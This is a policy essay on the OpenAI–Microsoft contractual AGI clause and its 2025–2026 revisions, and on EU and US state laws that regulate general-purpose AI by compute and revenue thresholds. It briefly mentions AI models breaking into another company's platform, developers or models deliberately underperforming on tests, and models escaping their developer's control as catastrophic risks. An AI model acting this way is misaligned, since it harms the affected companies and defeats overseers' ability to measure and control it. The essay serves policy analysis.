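From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave Microsoft certain rights only until AGI arrived, so both companies stood to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the date. This is the clearest example of a binding agreement whose terms depended on AGI, although outsiders know those terms mainly from company announcements and press reports.

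### Who could declare AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to change its focus by building a product. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), this meant that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

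The clause suited a nonprofit that had promised AGI to all of humanity, because OpenAI could take Microsoft's money without selling it AGI. OpenAI also limited its investors' returns, and in 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked that its board might eventually write them a check for the return they had agreed to, say "bye", and go back to working for humanity.

OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. A declaration would have released OpenAI from its obligations, and the main public standard for making one was a sentence in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, worried about a premature declaration. The possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI bargaining power, but actually making one would have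 been risky because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centers and Microsoft would probably have sued.

In a 2024 lawsuit, Elon Musk, who was not a party to the contract, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He withdrew the suit a few months later, before the court decided anything.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed to define AGI by profits. The Information, a technology news site, described the definition in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

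This term made sense for an investor, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay its early backers in full. Microsoft had no commercial reason to care whether those systems could also do other things humans can, such as follow the plot of a film.

The test is an odd definition of AGI because it ignores breadth. A system that only traded shares could pass if it traded well enough. The result also depends partly on the state of the market, because a system that could do every cognitive task might fail if three competitors sold equally good ones and drove the price down.

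The test is also harder to measure than it looks, because a company's accounts record the profits it has made, not the profits its systems have the "ability" to make. If OpenAI had relied on a sales forecast and Microsoft on the accounts, they would have argued about business projections instead of intelligence. The reported wording doesn't give a time limit either. A system that earned $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach the total, and someone would have to decide whether that counted.

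### The expert panel

Microsoft got a chance to renegotiate in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure as a for-profit company. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year. In October, the two companies announced a new agreement under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

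| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies | No longer matters to the payments |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
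| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Continue | None |

Microsoft gained the most from the changes to the clause. It would keep access to OpenAI's models even after AGI was achieved, and it could pursue AGI itself, alone or with other companies. It also received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI was able to restructure and gained more freedom to work with others, but agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

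The panel removed one serious fault, because the company that gained from a declaration could no longer settle the matter alone. But the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, as TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) noted. They also didn't explain in their announcement how the experts would test a system. Under the published terms, the panel had a role only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but apparently could not act if OpenAI made no declaration.

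OpenAI had little reason to stay silent, because verification would end its payments. The company paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If R is OpenAI's annual revenue and verification comes d years earlier than it otherwise would, OpenAI saves roughly:

0.2 × R × d

If OpenAI's revenue were a hypothetical $50 billion a year, moving the date of AGI by a month would be worth about $830 million, and moving it by a year would be worth $10 billion. Altman had doubted that people would agree even on the year.

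The companies limited some of this risk by adding fixed dates. Microsoft's rights to the research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so a deadlocked panel could not extend them forever. The published terms set no such limit on the payments, so OpenAI might have had to keep paying indefinitely if the experts never agreed that AGI had arrived.

The contract relied on experts to judge whether AGI had arrived, but it limited the work that might lead to AGI by training compute, a count of arithmetic operations that the companies could check in advance. Until someone declared AGI, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to develop it only within compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

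The Decoder argued that the panel had changed little because the companies with the most at stake still decided whether AGI had been reached. It also pointed out that Altman had dismissed AGI as "not a super useful term" only two months before signing a contract that depended on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also criticized the idea of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That goal would be an equally poor contract term, because they planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

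### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their existing agreement still applied. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same". They did not include the definition, so readers could not tell whether it still involved $100 billion.

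The Amazon partnership gave OpenAI another reason to want AGI verified. Under the October terms, certain interfaces that let other companies' software use OpenAI's models had to be hosted exclusively on Azure until AGI. Even calls that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon would have to run on Azure. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never took legal action.

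The companies instead negotiated an amendment, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27. It allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for predictable income, because OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI.

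The payments now stop at the end of 2030 or when they reach the cap, whichever comes first. An accountant can check both, which may be why the companies praised the amendment's "greater predictability". But its immediate purpose may have been to settle the problem with Amazon. The companies might have kept the AGI clause longer if OpenAI had been content with one cloud provider.

Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on July 28 that the companies had revised their agreement again, but this was probably a late report of the April deal. The terms in the article match April's: a non-exclusive license through 2032, capped payments through 2030 and no payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. On August 7, 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, still gave April as the date of the latest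 update. A note on OpenAI in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, doesn't help much because it mentions only the October 2025 agreement and not even the April amendment.

The annual report shows that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 30, a figure that combines revenue-share payments with other sales, such as cloud services. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported $10 billion for the following quarter alone, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Only part of this money would have depended on a verdict about AGI, but even a small part would have been enough to fund a major legal dispute. According to 陆, Wall Street analysts wanted to know how much of the $24.1 billion was revenue share.

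### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months after the clause ended. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*, he also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He was particularly impressed by how quickly Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets.

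Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, as quoted earlier, that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a yes could have sent the question to the panel and put OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk. By September, when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era, declaring AGI no longer had any contractual consequences.

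Information Age reported that Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Siegler agreed that it had become a marketing term, but found OpenAI's flippancy disappointing and thought the declaration undercut the real work and would not help with the growing backlash against AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes chips for training and running such models, and OpenAI is one of its major partners, so Huang also had a commercial interest in the announcement.

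Toby Walsh also objected to the evidence. Brockman had pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar games. Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only a part of human intelligence.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, thought OpenAI's own definitions were the problem. Like earlier critics, she objected that "economically valuable" gives less weight to activities such as care, and that "generally smarter than humans", another of OpenAI's phrases, doesn't specify which humans or what tools they have. She concluded from the public evidence that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to support the claim. Her reasoning would also make it hard to show that Astra was not AGI. A panel that accepted it could only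 have returned the contract to the companies and asked for a better definition.

Siegler expected nothing to change overnight. At the briefing, Aidan Clark of OpenAI had said that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for a model the company released, and Siegler thought this might matter more. If AI contributes more and more to building its successors, the effects could be large whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

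### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. According to Willison, the charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019.

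This trigger improves on the one in the Microsoft contract because it would take effect before AGI exists. Two years might be enough for rivals to merge their teams and slow down. But the trigger depends on a forecast, and OpenAI could choose one that suited it. For instance, the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues come much closer to meeting the trigger than the Metaculus date for general AI does.

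If "success" means reaching AGI first, a close race makes the trigger harder to meet. Suppose there is a 65% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years. A project would need about a 77% chance of being first to have better-than-even odds overall, since 0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.5. If there are only two contenders and they are equally likely to win, each has odds of 32.5%. The promise would then apply to neither of them, even though it was meant to prevent this kind of race.

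If success means only building AGI, whether first or second, both projects could have better-than-even odds. But the promise applies only if the other project also gets close before OpenAI does, and OpenAI could reply that it was just as close. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first, and OpenAI may never have to keep the promise.

Probably no one outside OpenAI could enforce the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The charter doesn't name a judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, how likely it is to succeed and what assistance to offer. A rival that sued would have difficulty because it gave OpenAI nothing in return for the promise, which contracts normally require. A state attorney general who supervises OpenAI's nonprofit might argue that the charter describes the nonprofit's purpose, but would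 still have to prove that the promise's conditions had been met. Even if OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, antitrust authorities could object to two leading companies agreeing not to compete.

The promise may still have some influence inside the company. Employees can quote it to their managers, and executives who ignored it would have to explain why. So it is useful as a statement of intent, but a government could not rely on it to stop a race.

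### What a regulator could do differently

OpenAI and Microsoft revised the contract three times in ways that made it depend less on anyone's idea of intelligence. They reportedly added a profit figure in 2023, brought in outside experts and some fixed dates in 2025, and relied on dates and a cap in 2026. Both companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable trigger, but they evidently still found AGI difficult to use as one.

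This is only one contract, though. OpenAI did not formally declare AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody knows whether the panel would have reached a credible verdict. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate each time, and they may have found the clause useful for years because its vagueness let them postpone an argument.

The contract rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI early, but a law that restricted AGI would reward it for denying that it had built AGI. Under such a law, Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch could have been evidence against OpenAI, and its lawyers would have advised him not to make them. A regulator should therefore worry less about premature announcements than about developers who say nothing or deliberately do badly on tests.

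A regulator would have some advantages over both companies. Its budget need not depend on whether a model is judged to be AGI, and a legislature could give it power to inspect unreleased models. It could publish its tests and the names of its experts in advance, set a deadline for their decision and let a court review it. Drug companies' licensing contracts already use regulators in a similar way. They often require a payment when a regulator approves a drug, so the two sides don't have to agree on whether it works.

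But drug regulators can ask whether a particular drug treats a particular disease. An AGI regulator would need to decide what to test before its independence could help, and it would face Johnson's questions about which humans and which tools. It could, however, impose duties one at a time, as a model shows each dangerous ability. The companies lacked that option because a contract that ends a license at AGI needs a single date.

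## Laws and reports that target general-purpose AI instead

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover models able to do many tasks. A company can work out whether these laws apply to it without deciding whether it has built an AGI. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computing to train.

### The argument for covering general-purpose AI

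The argument for targeting general-purpose AI starts with the number of things one model can do. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for grading exams would face stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, has no single intended purpose. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount how European lawmakers suddenly had to fit such models into a law designed for narrow ones. People use the same model to draft contracts, write bedtime stories and look for flaws in software, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Regulating the model itself avoids the need for such a list, which would miss some uses.

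These models can also be dangerous long before they match people at everything. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals were already using AI for scams and blackmail. Yet the leading models at the time had trouble counting the objects in a picture, so none of them met the any-task definition. This evidence is less persuasive to someone who fears only a machine that outperforms everybody at everything, but most governments have broader concerns.

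Regulators can also learn about a large training run before it ends, because developers can estimate training compute in advance. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's drafters reasoned that training takes so much planning that a developer will know beforehand whether it will cross the Act's compute threshold. Once a developer knows it will, it has at most two weeks to tell the Commission. Nobody could reliably give such notice about a model's abilities. The method depends on honest reporting, since the Commission can't see inside every data center.

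If developers reach AGI by improving the kind of models they build now, a law on general-purpose AI will already apply to it. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model under the EU's definition whether or not Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI. But the rules may not be strict enough, because lawmakers wrote them with weaker models in mind and none of the four laws would require a developer to ask permission before training an AGI.

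The EU's definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that some internal use counts as putting a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service the company sells. A laboratory that used an AGI only for its own internal AI research could still argue that the law did not yet apply. Anthropic's models already do a good deal of the company's research, so this exception could become important.

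Finally, people can support such a law without agreeing on what AGI is or when it will come. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 could agree with skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor that the developer of a powerful model should test it and report accidents. They could still disagree about whether a particular model is general enough to count, but mistakes about that usually do less harm than mistakes about whether one of the world's most powerful machines is AGI. A borderline general-purpose model is likely to be small, and the dispute is mostly over paperwork.

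### The EU's definition

European lawmakers went through several definitions of general-purpose AI. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, 2023) compares an early draft with proposals from five other sources. That draft covered systems that their providers intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. A program that only recognizes speech could have qualified, because phones, cars and call centers can all use it. The drafters had confused usefulness in many industries with the ability to do many tasks.

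In the final negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the developers of all foundation models to publish certain information, whatever the level of risk. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred a voluntary code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law is also tiered.

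The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, but only as one way to build such a model. *Recital 98*, an explanatory passage from the start of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, helps explain "significant generality". It counts models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mainly weights) and were trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data.

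A developer still could not tell from this whether a particular model qualified, so in July 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with the version released for public comment and shows that the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, from 10^22 FLOP.

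The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training compute C is about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A hundred fast chips could do that much training in under two weeks, so a university or a small company could cross this threshold.

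The threshold is only a guide. Under the Commission's guidelines, some models fall outside the definition even if they exceed the threshold, such as those that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose music. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is unusually general. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It can also revise them much more easily than lawmakers can amend the Act.

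The Act has a second tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could affect the whole EU market, for example by harming public health or security.

| | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | More than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Exceptions | A narrow model above the threshold is out, and a very general one below it is in | The provider can argue that the model belongs in the lower tier, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold |
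| Duties | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | The same, plus test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Open-source models | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

The Act uses the 10^25 figure as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act compares models with one another, while the any-task definition compares them with people. Comparing models with one another avoids having to decide which humans to use and what tools they may have. The standard also rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so the Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it necessary. The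 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated July 2026, still has 10^25.

Other parts of the Act are less clear. Lenhart and colleagues report that people who worked on the code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, argued about which risks are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Discrimination, for instance, is also a risk of much older software.

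The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The paper *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* welcomed the attempt to regulate the technology early but questioned whether anyone could enforce the rules or keep them up to date. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

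The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). After OpenAI's models broke into another company's platform in July, Brando Benifei, who had guided the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

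### Ways to define generality

Schuett expressed doubt about defining generality for AGI, but a law on general-purpose AI also needs some idea of what makes a model general. Uuk describes four ways to decide this, from a paper Uuk wrote with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Alex Tamkin.

| Approach | When a system is general-purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It can do more than a set number of distinct tasks | Someone has to decide what counts as one task |
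| Performance | It does different tasks well enough | Each task needs a measure and a pass mark |
| Adaptability | It can easily learn new tasks | Someone has to decide how much retraining is "easy" |
| Emergence | It can gain new abilities as its size or training grows | The abilities may be hard to predict |

One proposal for the quantity approach was for the EU to write an official list of tasks and count a system as general-purpose if it could reasonably be expected to do at least ten of them. The list would be easy to apply but would become outdated. The performance approach would exclude a simple autocomplete program, which could in theory help someone write any report but would do it badly.

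Gutierrez and others had already proposed a definition in 2022, which Uuk lists among the alternatives. It covers a system that can do a range of distinct tasks, or that someone can adapt to do them, "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". A voice assistant made of twenty separate programs, one for setting alarms, another for weather reports and so on, would pass a test that required ten tasks. But it isn't general-purpose under the 2022 definition, because its developers trained or built each program for its own task. A language model that was trained only to predict words but can also translate is general-purpose.

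The 2022 definition seems better than counting because it identifies why these models are hard to regulate, which is that they can do things nobody planned. It also settles a question Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raised about the word "general", since it covers both what a system can already do and what someone could adapt it to do. But it sets no minimum level of skill, and "a range" might mean three tasks or three thousand. A developer could also dispute what it had "intentionally" trained a model to do, because companies now train models on huge collections of tasks.

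The AI Act's definition combines several of these ideas. "A wide range of distinct tasks" is about quantity, "competently" is about performance, and being able to build the model into other products is close to adaptability. Uuk also recommended using the approaches together. But the Commission has not explained what "competently" means, and Lenhart and colleagues question whether the word belongs in the definition, since incompetence is often a reason to regulate people. A model that fluently gives bad medical advice may be more dangerous than one that gives good advice.

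Like the any-task definition, all these definitions leave some borderline cases unclear. They work better in law because a model only has to perform a minimum range of tasks to meet them. A regulator who has seen a model translate, write code and summarize court rulings can classify it as general-purpose without further testing.

### Three American states

American lawmakers put more weight on compute and money. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model" for large, broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control. The government planned to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the same threshold.

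California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) show.

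| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027 | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
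| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | File disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Publish safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

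The heaviest duties in all three states apply only to large developers. A company can check its accounts to see whether it meets the revenue test. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said he wanted to cover "a small number of well-resourced companies". The governor had vetoed his earlier, stricter bill after strong opposition from industry and some academics.

The laws define the harm they are meant to prevent without mentioning human-level intelligence. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definitions in New York and Illinois are almost identical,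 according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Courts regularly decide whether a risk is foreseeable, though people can disagree about the answer.

New York's law shows that a statute can target general-purpose AI and still be unclear. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then aligned it with California's law. They replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed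 rules.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but a weak framework is easy to follow. Lenhart and colleagues similarly worry that a company could satisfy SB 53 on paper without changing its practices.

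By their wording, these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in the three states, which in practice includes every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company could withdraw from all three, but it would lose a great many customers.

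### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is also about general-purpose AI. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where they declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. Bengio and colleagues therefore concentrate on the most capable general-purpose systems and on what they call emerging risks, which arise at the limit of what AI can do. Partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel, they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

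The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI mainly because of an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. AGI would have been a poor subject for the report because there were forecasts about it but very little evidence of harm. General-purpose AI had already been used in scams and cyberattacks, which the report could examine while still discussing loss of control as a future risk.

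The choice of subject probably made cooperation easier too. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, the EU and Rwanda, nominated experts to advise on the report. The experts didn't have to agree on when AGI will arrive, which they would have had trouble doing. This only weakly supports writing laws the same way, because the report makes no policy recommendations and nobody can be fined if its scope is slightly wrong.

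### AGI by another route

LawAI objected to rules tied to a particular method because a small team might build very powerful AI without a huge training run. The European and American laws would treat such a breakthrough quite differently.

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* bases the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model on what the model can do, and mentions reinforcement learning and other training methods only as examples. If the team's model could competently do a wide range of tasks, it would qualify even if training it took very little computing. The European Commission could also classify it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission would consider factors such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. It also considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover AI agents.

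The state laws would probably not cover the breakthrough. The truly intelligent machine that Joscha Bach described would have read far less than a person, so it might not have a "broad data set", and it would almost certainly fall short of 10^26 operations. The team that built it might not have $500 million in revenue either. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would then have to pass them, which could be too slow if the breakthrough is dangerous.

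More ordinary changes in technology could also open gaps. Lenhart and colleagues point out that SB 53 may not count the computing a model uses while it answers questions. It may also miss a small model that learned from a larger one, or a group of small models that are powerful only in combination. These gaps matter more when training compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

The best way to meet this objection is to add a provision based on a model's abilities, as the EU did. This brings back some of the vagueness of an AGI definition, but officials need the provision only for unusual cases.

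### Harmless models

A broad category will also include harmless models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that compute thresholds could cover harmless uses of large computers, such as climate modeling. That could happen under a law that used only compute, but the actual laws also require generality, and a climate model can't do unrelated tasks such as writing or translation.

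A small company's chatbot with a few billion parameters may well take more than 10^23 FLOP to train and so count as a general-purpose AI model in the EU, although it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe. The EU requires little of such a company. It has to document the model, respect copyright and summarize the training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source license, it may not have to supply the documentation.

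These duties also don't apply to most companies that adapt someone else's model, because such companies count as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For example, a hospital adapting a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider only if it used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even then it would have to document only its own changes.

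The American thresholds are much harder to reach. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois passed its law, according to Crowell & Moring, although analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless legislators raise the threshold, laws they wrote for a few exceptional models will cover many ordinary ones. The revenue test should limit the heaviest duties to fairly few companies, but a company with $400 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties even if its model were extremely dangerous.

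General-purpose AI is also too narrow a category to cover some dangers. A model that designs proteins or viruses but can't hold a conversation may be more dangerous than most chatbots. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have nothing similar. The any-task definition would miss such a model too, so this gap is a reason to add a rule for biology rather than to return to AGI.

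### Rules for uses instead of models

The strongest alternative to a law on general-purpose AI is a law on its uses. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should usually target applications and their consequences, because different uses of general-purpose AI cause problems that have little in common. A model that screens job applicants may discriminate, one that drafts legal documents may invent cases, and one that writes code may leave security holes. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the size of the model, so rules for the model itself end up broad but "shallow".

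They also doubt that a developer can test for harm before release. A company can measure how accurately a narrow program does its one job, but a general-purpose model's effects depend on how other people adapt it and where they use it. For similar reasons, courts have been reluctant to blame the makers of general-purpose products. For example, people don't sue a telephone manufacturer when robbers use its phones to plan a bank raid.

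Wang and colleagues' best example of a rule that went wrong is the EU's strict regulation of crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations in plants. The resulting crops had the traits farmers wanted but fell outside the rules, even though they may be at least as risky. AI developers could respond similarly to a compute threshold by staying just below it.

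The European rules on crops failed because they depended on the technique used. The state laws could have a similar problem because their threshold is fixed. The problem is smaller for the EU's AI Act, because its definition covers any model that is general enough, whatever the technique.

Wang and colleagues do accept rules for particular technologies as a last resort, when rules for uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They think the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI, such as help with biological weapons, can justify acting before the harm occurs, since a law against using such weapons does little good after an attack. Their position is fairly close to that of the American states, which single out a few models because of catastrophic risks.

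The EU's lower tier is harder to defend on those grounds, since a missing copyright policy is not a catastrophe. Its justification is that rules on how AI is used depend on it. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't meet its own legal duties unless it knows what the model can do and how the developer trained it, and the lower tier requires the developer to provide that information.

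Europe also regulates specific uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses, such as grading exams and sorting job applications. The newest ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2. Lawmakers can ban a harmful practice without deciding how general the software is, which is a clear advantage over rules for models.

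But rules for how AI is used have been slow to take effect. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, while its rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Gao reports that only eight member states had named a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Many authorities have to be ready because AI is used in schools, banks and hospitals across 27 countries, whereas a single office can supervise the few companies that develop the largest models.

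Rules that target uses can also put duties on the wrong person. Lenhart and colleagues repeat an example from Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in which a teacher grades students with a chatbot. Grading is a high-risk use, so the teacher or the school might become the legal provider of a high-risk system and have to manage risks in a model they can't inspect. The developer knows the model much better but may not know about this use.

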